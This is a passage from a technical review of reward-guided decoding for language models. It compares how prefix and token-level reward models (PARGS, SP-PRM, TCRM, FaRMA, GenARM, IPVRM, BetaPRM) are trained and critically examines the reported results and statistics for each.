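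GPT-4's verdicts follow the same pattern. It preferred the PARGS summary to the ARGS summary in 73% of cases, with no ties. PARGS won 49% and lost 40% of the comparisons on HH-RLHF, and won 42% and lost 35% on UltraFeedback. These margins are narrow if GPT-4 judged about 100 pairs. Human evaluators compared 20 pairs from UltraFeedback, preferring PARGS in nine and ARGS in one, with ten ties.

Best-of-10 remains well ahead of sampled PARGS on two of the three tasks, by 1.05 points on dialogue and 0.94 on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 also favored best-of-10 on both. If the full-response model that scored the outputs also chose the best-of-10 winners, it gave best-of-10 an advantage, but that advantage would not apply to GPT-4's evaluation.

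In English-to-German translation, greedy PARGS scored 33.2 on BLEU, above ordinary greedy decoding (31.7) and ARGS (29.4), but the uncertainty noted earlier is too large to confirm either gain. The training data were unusually suitable because each preferred translation was an edited version of the rejected one. The two can be identical up to the first correction, so the label applies directly to the word that differs.

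ARGS picked tokens greedily in these tests and PARGS sampled them, so the fair way to measure the effect of training on prefixes is to compare ARGS with greedy PARGS. In that comparison, the gain falls from 0.79 to 0.49 points on summaries, disappears on dialogue, and stays the same on UltraFeedback.

The reward model for summaries had also received more training. Rashid and colleagues trained an existing reward model for another pass on prefixes, but they don't report ARGS results for a model given an extra pass on full responses. The average reward also varied with the amount of prefix data. With as many prefixes as full examples, it was 1.64, hardly better than ARGS. With 1.5 times as many, it was 2.32, and further data made little difference. They interpret this as diminishing returns, but a jump followed by a plateau could also reflect variation between training runs, especially since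 each average comes from only 100 outputs.

A separate test of the settings raises another doubt. PARGS earned a reward of 3.88 with ten candidates and β = 1.5, but going to fifteen candidates lowered it to 2.07. Five extra candidates shouldn't lower the reward that much if bad ones reliably get low scores. The main experiment on summaries also used ten candidates and β = 1.5, yet PARGS earned only 2.36 there, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the posts or in the model that scored the results.

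Rashid and colleagues also asked two people which of two truncated summaries looked more promising. The original reward model agreed with them in 43% to 50% of cases on truncated summaries and in 80% on full ones. These figures are very rough because the 40 examples were split among four lengths. Rashid and colleagues report agreement only for the original model. Measuring it for the retrained model would have tested the remedy directly.

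### A condition that forces ties

Xie and colleagues use the same basic idea in SP-PRM, but they start from a different account of what a prefix score should be. They want score consistency, which means that if one finished response ranks above another, its prefix should also rank above the other's prefix at every length.

The two-token example showed that this can force unequal tokens to have the same score. The same happens whenever two prefixes have overlapping ranges of final reward, because either one can lead to the better response. If the completions of prefix P have rewards between 0 and 5, and those of prefix Q between 4 and 9, P and Q have to get the same score, even if Q leads to the better response 99 times in 100.

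Ties also spread to prefixes that don't overlap. A third prefix whose completions earn between 8 and 12 overlaps with Q but not with P, yet all three must have the same score because Q ties with both. An insult or an apology can follow almost any opening, so nearly all prefixes of the same length overlap if every possible continuation counts. A perfectly consistent reward model would therefore give almost the same score to every prefix until the response was nearly complete.

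A reward model that returns 0 for every prefix satisfies the condition perfectly but gives the decoder no guidance. Xie and colleagues overlook this case in their proof that consistency leads to the best response. They show that no other token scores higher than the right one, then conclude that the decoder will pick it. But when every token ties, the decoder could pick any of them.

Their training doesn't impose the condition. Without the filter described below, the loss compares equal-length prefixes, as in PARGS, so it pushes the scores towards the chance of being preferred. If P's completion is preferred to Q's one time in 100, the loss is lower when Q scores well above P than when they tie.

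### Random cuts and a second reward model

SP-PRM cuts each pair of responses at a random number of random positions, from zero to ten. Cutting a 100-token pair at every token would produce 100 training examples that mostly repeat one another, so random cuts cover far more responses in a dataset of the same size. They also gave slightly better results in most tests. With ARGS and an 8-billion-parameter language model, for example, the replies won or tied against unsteered ones 55.33% of the time with random cuts and 51.67% with a cut at every token.

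The more unusual step brings in a second reward model, the reference reward model, which learned from full responses and stays fixed. (It has nothing to do with the reference model that writes the text.) It scores both prefixes in every truncated pair. If it ranks them the same way as the inherited label, the pair stays in the training data, and otherwise its weight is zero. Each surviving pair gets a weight of 1/H, where

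H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p), with p = σ(size of the gap between the two scores)

H is the entropy of the reference reward model's predicted preference, so a confident prediction has low entropy and a large weight. A gap near zero gives a weight of about 1.4, a gap of 3 gives 5.2, and a gap of 5 gives 25. A few pairs with wide gaps can therefore outweigh dozens of pairs with narrow gaps.

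Xie and colleagues justify the filter by citing the reference reward model's agreement with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 about which fragment is better. This agreement concerns the quality of the fragments as written, but decoding requires an estimate of how good the finished response is likely to be. The filter also relies on a full-response model's prefix scores, which SP-PRM is meant to improve.

This filtering removes every label that disagrees with the reference reward model. For example, if the reference reward model ranks the Sydney opening below another fragment, training keeps the pairs in which the Sydney opening lost to that fragment and deletes the pairs in which it won, however many there were. The human preferences therefore affect which pairs stay in the data, but not which prefix is labeled as preferred in those pairs. A retrained model could bring its loss close to zero by copying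 the reference reward model's rankings and widening the gaps between scores.

Training only on cases where the label and the reference reward model agree discards the evidence about poor-looking openings that lead to good responses. The retrained model could still improve on the reference reward model in places, because it may rely on features that those cases share.

### What SP-PRM improves

GPT-4 compared replies to HH-RLHF prompts with those of the unsteered language model. The table gives the percentage of wins and ties. In the last column, the reward model learned from prefixes with inherited labels but without the filter or the weights:

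| Search method | Language model | Original reward model | SP-PRM | Without the reference reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3B | 56.33 | 57.00 | 46.00 |
| ARGS | 8B | 52.67 | 55.33 | 47.67 |
| 30-token chunks | 3B | 68.00 | 74.33 | 64.67 |
| 30-token chunks | 8B | 66.00 | 70.33 | 62.00 |
| Best-of-16 | 3B | 69.00 | 67.00 | 64.33 |
| Best-of-16 | 8B | 67.33 | 71.33 | 65.00 |
| Best-of-64 | 3B | 71.67 | 77.67 | 67.00 |
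| Best-of-64 | 8B | 70.33 | 75.00 | 66.00 |

Every figure is consistent with a sample of 300 prompts. If that was the sample size, SP-PRM changed the outcome of ARGS with the smaller model by two prompts, which is too few to mean anything. The chunk-level search extends each of eight partial responses by 30 tokens in eight ways, then keeps the best eight of the 64 results. There the gain was 19 prompts, which is more promising but could still be due to chance. The gains in seven of the eight rows are better evidence than any single gain.

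Best-of-64 gained about as much as the chunk-level search, even though it never scores a prefix. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from scoring finished responses more accurately. The reward model may have learned this from the reference reward model, which is larger (7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion).

The last column is the strongest evidence against using inherited labels alone, because plain prefix training did worse than no retraining in all eight rows. In the paper's example of this failure with ARGS, a recipe for eggs and tomatoes ends "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Xie and colleagues attribute this to a loss of semantic understanding.

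This conflicts with PARGS, which trained on prefixes in much the same way and did at least as well as ARGS on every task. The two experiments differ in their reward models, the amount of data and how they cut the responses. A change in the scale of the scores could also hurt ARGS, which kept a weight of 1.5 throughout, but not the chunk-level search, which only ranks candidates. Retraining on a fifth of HH-RLHF, with about five overlapping fragments per pair, may also have made the reward model worse at scoring complete responses. The drop under best-of-N fits that explanation. If it is right, the filter may help mainly by keeping the retrained model close to a good full-response model.

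### Lower rewards and other puzzles

Under best-of-N, SP-PRM lowered the average reward on HH-RLHF even where GPT-4 judged the replies better. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 3.03 to 2.89 for best-of-16 and from 3.26 to 3.04 for best-of-64. The drop doesn't mean SP-PRM failed, because Xie and colleagues measured the reward with the response-level model used in decoding, apparently the original one. Choosing the response that this model scores highest out of 64 already gives the maximum reward for that set, so no other selection method can exceed it.

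The rewards for the other methods are more informative, because SP-PRM did not have that disadvantage with them. Using its retrained prefix scores raised the original reward model's rating of the text from 2.51 to 2.60 for ARGS and from 3.09 to 3.19 for the chunk-level search. These gains are small compared with the reported spread of 0.13 to 0.46.

But the reward under best-of-N went up on Reddit summaries and GSM8K. On GSM8K, with eight candidates and a 1-billion-parameter model, it rose from −2.35 to 0.28. The reward can't rise if the original model scored the same responses it had chosen from, so either the responses or the scoring must have differed.

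For summaries, Xie and colleagues report ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, for six search methods with and without SP-PRM on two language models. In all twelve cases, the larger model's score is exactly 0.0504 higher than the smaller model's. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount every time, so these figures are best left out of the evidence until someone explains the pattern.

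On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 61.5% without steering, 55.0% with ARGS and 61.0% with ARGS and SP-PRM. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.0%, 45.5% and 52.5%. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost under ARGS, but both models were still slightly more accurate without steering. With the chunk-level search, retraining raised the larger model's accuracy from 65.5% to 68.0%. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, SP-PRM lowered the success rate of attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 42.8% under ARGS and from 35.6% to 33.2% under the chunk-level search.

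Xie and colleagues also repeated their test on truncated HH-RLHF pairs. After SP-PRM training, the reward models gave the preferred response's prefix the higher score in about 65% of pairs at 50 tokens, up from 60%. This gain is modest for a measure that the training directly targets, but there was little room for a larger one, since the standard model that Nikulkov trained on this dataset reached only 72.2% on whole responses. At five tokens, the retrained models were above 55%, compared with 57% before, so there is no sign of improvement in the first few words, where a token-by-token decoder makes choices that affect the rest of the response.

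## Which other training objectives make the score meaningful at every token?

A reward model trained on prefixes with inherited labels learns roughly how often a response with one prefix beats a response with another. Other objectives give the prefix score a different meaning, such as the average final reward, the reward of the best possible ending, or one token's share of the total reward. Most of them need no annotation beyond what developers already collect. The choice of objective matters because a scorer can learn the intended quantity perfectly and still lead a decoder away from the target distribution π*.

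### Predicting the final reward from every prefix

The simplest objective takes a finished text with a known reward and trains the scorer to output that reward at every token. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a small language model, using two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The loss for a text of l tokens with label r is a weighted average of squared errors:

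L = Σ t · (s_t − r)² / Σ t, summed over t = 1 to l

Here s_t is the score after t tokens. Squared error is lowest when the score equals the mean reward. In the two-token example, token A leads to a reward of 3 one time in five and otherwise to 0, so its average loss is 0.2 · (s − 3)² + 0.8 · s², which is lowest at s = 0.6. To learn the soft value with squared error, a scorer would have to predict exp(β · r) and take the logarithm afterwards, and a few high rewards would dominate the training.

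The weight t is larger for later prefixes. In a 100-token text, the first ten tokens together receive about 1% of the weight, although a decoder's earliest choices affect everything after them.

People labeled the comments directly, whereas Rashid and colleagues suggest taking labels from a full-response reward model. The scorer therefore learned the average label of comments that begin in a certain way, regardless of who wrote them. That suits toxicity, because an insult stays in the text. In tests with continuations of up to 20 tokens, the method had the lowest average toxicity of those compared, as measured by an outside classifier. It also steered sentiment well. Deng and Raffel left harder goals, such as following instructions, to future work. The small scorer added about 3% to the computation of a 65-billion-parameter model but more than tripled that of GPT-2 Large.

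*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains a prefix scorer to predict the mean reward under the reference model. In one version, the reference model writes complete responses, an ordinary reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict each final score from every prefix. The other version, CD-Q, replaces the single observed score with the average of the prefix scorer's own scores after each possible next token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model would choose one token 70% of the time and another 30%, and the scorer currently assigns them 2 and 1, the training target for the prefix is 1.7. The target comes from the reward model only at the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from text that another model wrote, but it still needs the reference model's probabilities.

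One of the paper's experiments used response length as the reward, which rules out reward-model errors. Choosing among six candidates per block with CD-Q gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing whole blocks improved the replies substantially, though less than best-of-N did, and steering every token hardly helped. Shorter blocks also gave a worse trade-off than longer ones. So even a scorer trained on every prefix can be too inaccurate to separate candidates that differ by one token.

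### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Nikulkov's method, TCRM, also learns the mean final reward, but it needs no rollouts and no labels beyond ordinary preference pairs. The reward model's own score for the finished response serves as the reward to predict. Training keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms for each response:

Lookahead = Σ (s_k − sg(s_K))²

Smoothness = Σ (s_k − sg(s_{k+1}))²

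Both sums run over every token k before the last one, K. The stop-gradient (sg) holds the value inside it fixed during training, so the loss can change s_k but can't directly change the score it is compared with. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1.

The lookahead term is the squared error from before, so it is minimized when the score at a prefix equals the mean final score of the responses that begin with that prefix. The smoothness term leads to the same result one token at a time. The score just before the end is trained toward the average of the final scores that can follow it, the score before that toward the average of those averages, and so on back to the start. In the two-token example, the scores after A and B become 0.6 and 1. If both tokens are equally probable, the score before them becomes 0.8, the mean reward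 of all the responses.

The two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning use lookahead targets and smoothness targets. Lookahead targets are noisy because each response supplies one outcome. Smoothness targets are less noisy, but they are wrong whenever the next score is wrong.

Without the stop-gradient, the smoothness term would pull both neighbouring scores towards each other. The best score at each token would then be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, instead of equal to the expected final score. The lookahead term would also pull the final score towards the earlier scores, although the final score is supposed to reflect what people preferred.

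Nikulkov writes that removing the stop-gradient from the lookahead term damages final accuracy faster, but the paper's tables show the opposite. With the term weighted at 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. With a weight of 1, it was 72.8% and 83.8%. Perhaps the two tables' captions are swapped. Until that is clear, the case for the stop-gradient is only theoretical. The drop to 72.8% also shows that the stop-gradient can't fully protect the final score, because the same network weights produce all the scores.

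With suitable weights, the two terms together raise accuracy halfway through the response from 51.1% to 84.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, while accuracy at the end falls only from 92.6% to 92.5%. The lookahead term alone gave 77.9% halfway at the weight used in the main experiments. The smoothness term alone needed a weight of 3 to reach 82.1% halfway, and final accuracy then fell to 91.5%.

Part of this success comes from the dataset. The largest TCRM model was 88.9% accurate after half of each response and 93.6% at the end, so the better response must be identifiable early in most of these pairs. On HH-RLHF, TCRM reached only 66.1% halfway, and a model trained on the first dataset and tested on HH-RLHF reached 58.0%.

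Nikulkov also checked whether the scores behave like averages. Early in a response, they were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. Exact averages would also be off in this way until the text shows which response is better. But scores that were high partway through a response also tended to rise further, which exact averages would not do. TCRM therefore seems to understate the differences between prefixes. A decoder could partly correct for this with a larger reward weight w.

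### Finding errors is a different test

ProcessBench measures whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. An 8-billion-parameter TCRM model, trained on mathematics with labels only for the final answer, averaged 44.9. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels averaged 78.3. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 73.5, so size isn't the main reason for the gap. Other step-labelled models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 26.6 and 56.5, so step labels don't guarantee a high score.

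A low ProcessBench score doesn't necessarily make a scorer bad for decoding. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can tell if the text so far is correct, while TCRM predicts how the finished response will score. If a model usually corrects a certain error later in the response, an accurate prediction of the mean final reward should barely fall when the error occurs, and ProcessBench would count that as a miss.

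Nikulkov did not test TCRM in guided decoding. The nearest test used it in PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs both a reward model and a value model. One frozen TCRM served as both, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar rewards on held-out prompts. In a variant with a small trainable adapter for the value model, an AI judge preferred the resulting language model in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 34.3%.

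PPO is a weak test of prefix scores because it tolerates errors in them. With the settings in these experiments, it subtracts the prefix score from the final reward and learns from the difference, so a poor prefix score makes learning noisier but doesn't systematically favour the wrong tokens. A decoder such as ARGS adds the prefix score directly to a token's log-probability, so an error can immediately change the text.

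### The best next token

Rashid and colleagues train their scorer, FaRMA, to predict the reward of the best possible ending. Checking every ending is impossible, so they impose a local rule:

V(p) = max over v of V([p, v])

A prefix p must score the same as its best one-token extension. If this rule holds at every prefix, it also holds for longer extensions, so the score of p equals the reward of its best completion. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete responses, which ties the scores to preferences, and a squared penalty for breaking the rule on prefixes of preferred responses.

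An ordinary reward model would need one pass per vocabulary token to find the maximum score over next tokens. FaRMA has the output layer of a language model, so a single pass over p scores every possible next token. This makes the training practical and speeds up decoding. On Reddit summaries, ARGS made about 597 reward-model calls per response and FaRMA made 53, one for each token.

Rashid and colleagues argue that inherited labels can misrank openings, using a dataset of three comparisons as an example. The best response beats a rival, and the rival beats two weak responses that share the best one's opening. The shared opening therefore wins only one of the three comparisons, and prefix training scores it below the rival's opening. This ranking is right if the decoder's continuations will resemble the data, and wrong only if the decoder can reliably find the one good ending.

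According to their theorem, FaRMA scores a prefix of the best response at least as high as any other prefix, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The theorem allows ties, and exact best-completion scores would produce many near-ties, as explained earlier.

With limited data, taking the maximum causes another problem, because it favors tokens whose scores are too high by error as well as tokens that are good. If 50,000 tokens had equal true values and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be too high by about 0.4. The rule then passes that error back to earlier prefixes. Also, most tokens never follow a given prefix in the training data, so neither loss compares their scores with a real outcome.

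Nevertheless, FaRMA did well for its speed. A full-response reward model scored 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies per method:

| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: minutes | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
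| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so the lead over ARGS and PARGS on summaries looks real, but the order on dialogue is much less certain. With higher thresholds, CARDS reached 2.60 on summaries and 2.81 on dialogue, but took 78 and 50 minutes respectively. Rashid and colleagues left best-of-N out of the comparison because CARDS had beaten it elsewhere.

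FaRMA also produces some poor text despite its good average reward. In the published dialogue example, it recommends a book called "The Ethics of Autonomy" by John Rawls, who wrote no such book.

### A reward for each token

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives each token its own reward and adds these up. The reward of a response is its log-probability under a second language model, π_r:

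r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the totals for the two responses in a pair. During decoding, each token's probability is proportional to π_ref(v) · π_r(v)^β, so each step takes one pass through each model. (Xu and colleagues write the exponent as 1/β.)

Xu and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes no preferences, even though log-probabilities can't be positive and the probabilities at each step must sum to one. For any reward function r, the distribution proportional to exp(r) has log-probabilities that equal r minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss ignores that constant.

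The theorem doesn't make the token-by-token sampling exact. In the two-token example, three finished responses are possible, with rewards of 3, 0 and 1. Perfect training would give them probabilities proportional to e³, e⁰ and e¹ (leaving out a scale factor that the loss applies to the totals), so the two that start with A would have 89% of the total. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so at β = 1 GenARM picks A 89% of the time, while π* picks it 64% of the time. GenARM picks A too often because π_r counts A's good ending at full weight, although the reference model writes that ending only one time in five. After A, GenARM chooses between the two endings with the correct probabilities.

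With real data, the Bradley-Terry loss also compares only the totals of the responses in the dataset. It doesn't directly determine how much of a total belongs to each token.

GenARM works well despite this. In the HH-RLHF test described earlier, it clearly beat ARGS and Transfer Q* and scored 51.4% against a DPO model. It generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, slightly faster than ARGS.

Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter scorer to guide language models of up to 70 billion parameters on 805 prompts. This guidance closed more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the largest unsteered model and its DPO version when both were compared with a common 7-billion-parameter opponent. With GPT-4 as the opponent, it closed between 50% and just over 60% of the gap. GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons, but best-of-16 had the higher win rate against GPT-4 after a correction for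 length. ARGS produced gibberish in these experiments at a reward weight of 1.5, so the weight was reduced to 0.4.

### Implicit rewards

A language model tuned with DPO also defines an implicit reward, proportional to log(π_φ / π_ref), where π_φ is the tuned model. Like GenARM's reward, it is a sum over tokens.

In the ideal case, this sum has the right meaning at every prefix. If π_φ equals π*, the earlier formula for the probability of a prefix gives

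log(π*(p | x) / π_ref(p | x)) = β · V(p) − log Z(x)

where V is the soft value. The running total of the log-ratios is therefore the soft value, apart from scale and a constant for the prompt. In the two-token example, the totals after A and B differ by 0.57, exactly the difference between their soft values of 1.57 and 1.

If the decoder adds these log-ratios at full strength to the reference model's log-probabilities, the reference terms cancel and the decoder samples from π_φ. A separate guidance step is therefore useful only if the developer changes the strength or guides a different model.

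Real training doesn't reach the ideal case. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss, like GenARM's, constrains only the total score for each response in the data. The token scores may then reward a format that happens to accompany success.

This doesn't make the scores useless halfway. Nikulkov trained implicit reward models on the same data as TCRM:

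| Starting model | TCRM, end | TCRM, middle | Implicit, end | Implicit, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.2% | 63.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 57.6% | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.4% | 74.3% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.6% | 88.7% | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.6% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 78.3% |

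The implicit models lose only about four or five points when they score half a response instead of a whole one, and they beat TCRM at the halfway point for three of the seven starting models. A likely reason is that their scores are running totals. Each token adds a little, so half a response usually contains a good part of the final total. An ordinary reward model computes a new score at each token, so its score can change by any amount from one token to the next.

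But at the end of the response, the implicit models are 6 to 11 points less accurate than the standard ones. Some of that gap may be because Nikulkov trained the implicit models with different software and a much lower learning rate.

Gao and colleagues propose a correction, IPVRM, that keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every prefix. The score after t tokens is the running total divided by t, because totals tend to grow with length. At every prefix, the loss pushes this score above a margin m if the final answer is correct and below −m if it is wrong. A correct first half of a failed solution therefore gets a negative label, but the labels for similar prefixes average out over many solutions, as in the verifiers described earlier.

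If the model were trained without a margin and on unselected solutions, its score would estimate the probability that a prefix leads to the right answer. Because Gao and colleagues use a margin and train on one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, they treat the score as a way to rank prefixes, not as a calibrated probability.

IPVRM scored higher on ProcessBench than an earlier implicit method that learned only from totals. The average rose from 25.4 to 39.1 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 42.2 to 45.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. In best-of-N on two mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.1% for the smaller model but only from 46.7% to 46.8% for the larger one. Training at every prefix evidently helps most when the model is small or the text differs from the training data, as it does in ProcessBench.

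But in the ProcessBench test, Gao and colleagues scored each step by the log-ratios within that step alone, instead of using the prefix score that IPVRM was trained to produce, because this worked better for all the implicit models. The result is good evidence that the training improves step scores, but weaker evidence that the scores of whole prefixes are right.

### How far to trust a learned value

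A scorer can predict the same value for two prefixes even when one prediction is less reliable than the other. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model, BetaPRM, to distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. For each prefix in the training data, a language model wrote 16 continuations, of which K reached the right answer. Standard training treats K/16 as the true chance of success, even though a prefix with a true chance of 50% would usually produce anywhere from 6 to 10 successes.

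BetaPRM outputs a mean and a concentration, which together define a range of plausible success rates. Suppose the mean is 0.5. At a concentration of 2, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so each possible count of successes in 16 attempts has a probability of 5.9%. At a very high concentration, the rate is almost certainly 0.5, which gives 8 successes a probability of 19.6% and 12 successes only 2.8%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed count, so a high concentration lowers the loss when the mean is accurate but raises it sharply when the mean is inaccurate.

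This measures the scorer's uncertainty about a prefix's success rate, which is different from its uncertainty about the outcome. Even when the success rate is known to be exactly 50%, the outcome of any one completion is still uncertain.

Li and colleagues used BetaPRM to choose among 16 solutions to mathematics problems with images. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model. The selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain. A second procedure stopped generating once the best solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise wrote new continuations from doubtful points. It needed up to 33.6% fewer tokens than best-of-16. A token-level decoder could similarly reduce w where the concentration is low, but these experiments don't test that.

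Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, point out that a scorer that reads only the prompt and prefix must infer both what a good answer is and how the language model will behave. This difficulty may explain some of the doubt. Their method also gives the scorer several other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards. The average of those rewards estimates the value of an empty response, and the scorer can compare the prefix with responses whose rewards are known. The scorer became more accurate when given more responses.

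The extra responses must not include the one being scored. When Manvi and colleagues included it along with its reward, training error fell to zero because the scorer could copy the reward, but its token scores were useless on new text. They use the method to train language models, but a decoder could also use it by generating a few complete responses before it starts steering, which would take far less compute than rollouts at every token.

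### Whose continuations count

The two-token example shows how the objectives would differ even with perfect training. The second column gives A's score minus B's, and the third gives the probability of choosing A at β = 1, which is 0.64 under π*:

| Training objective | A minus B | Probability of A | Continuations behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the final reward | −0.40 | 0.40 | Those in the training data |
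| Best next token | 2.00 | 0.88 | The best one |
| Sum of token log-probabilities | 2.05 | 0.89 | All possible texts, counted equally |
| Implicit reward | 0.57 | 0.64 | The reference model's |

The regression row assumes that the reference model wrote the training data. If a stronger model wrote it, A might succeed more often in that data than when the reference model continues it, which would make A's score too high for the reference model. TCRM learns from whichever responses are in the preference dataset, and IPVRM learns from solutions written by the model that Gao and colleagues are about to train. They keep updating IPVRM during that training because a prefix's chance of success changes as the model changes.

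A scorer often works with a model it wasn't trained for. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* moved its scorer from the smallest PaLM 2 model to larger ones without retraining, and blockwise selection then did about as well as best-of-N. But those models all belong to one family, and GenARM also guided models from a single family. These results don't show that a scorer would transfer to a model that behaves differently, such as one that usually corrects its own mistakes.

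### Accuracy on finished text

A scorer can become less accurate on complete responses as it improves on prefixes. On HH-RLHF pairs, the original reward model in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* was 70.9% accurate, while the two prefix scorers that learned from it were about 63% accurate. The paper attributes the drop to noisy training data. Accuracy on complete responses matters during decoding because the end-of-sequence token competes with tokens that continue the text, and because blockwise methods may compare finished candidates with unfinished ones.

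Gao and colleagues show the trade-off by changing which prefixes count most in the loss. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, extra weight on late prefixes raised best-of-N accuracy on one benchmark from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. Extra weight on early prefixes lowered best-of-N accuracy to 43.1% and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1. TCRM avoids most of this trade-off, but only within a narrow range of weights. When the lookahead term was used alone, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 cut final accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% and halfway accuracy from 77.9% to 66.8%.

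A developer can also keep the original reward model and use it to choose among finished responses. That doesn't help with deciding when to stop, which requires scores for finished and unfinished text on the same scale.

### The cost of training

Training time depends mostly on whether the objective needs new text. GenARM took 12,162 seconds to train, 4% longer than an ordinary reward model of the same size. FaRMA trained faster than the ordinary reward model on all three datasets, for example in 70 minutes instead of 90 on summaries. TCRM uses outputs the network already computes.

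By contrast, the simpler version of Controlled Decoding works best when the reference model generates the training responses, and BetaPRM's data required 16 continuations for every prefix. Labelling ten evenly spaced prefixes of a 200-token response, from token 20 to token 200, could require generating more than 14,000 tokens.
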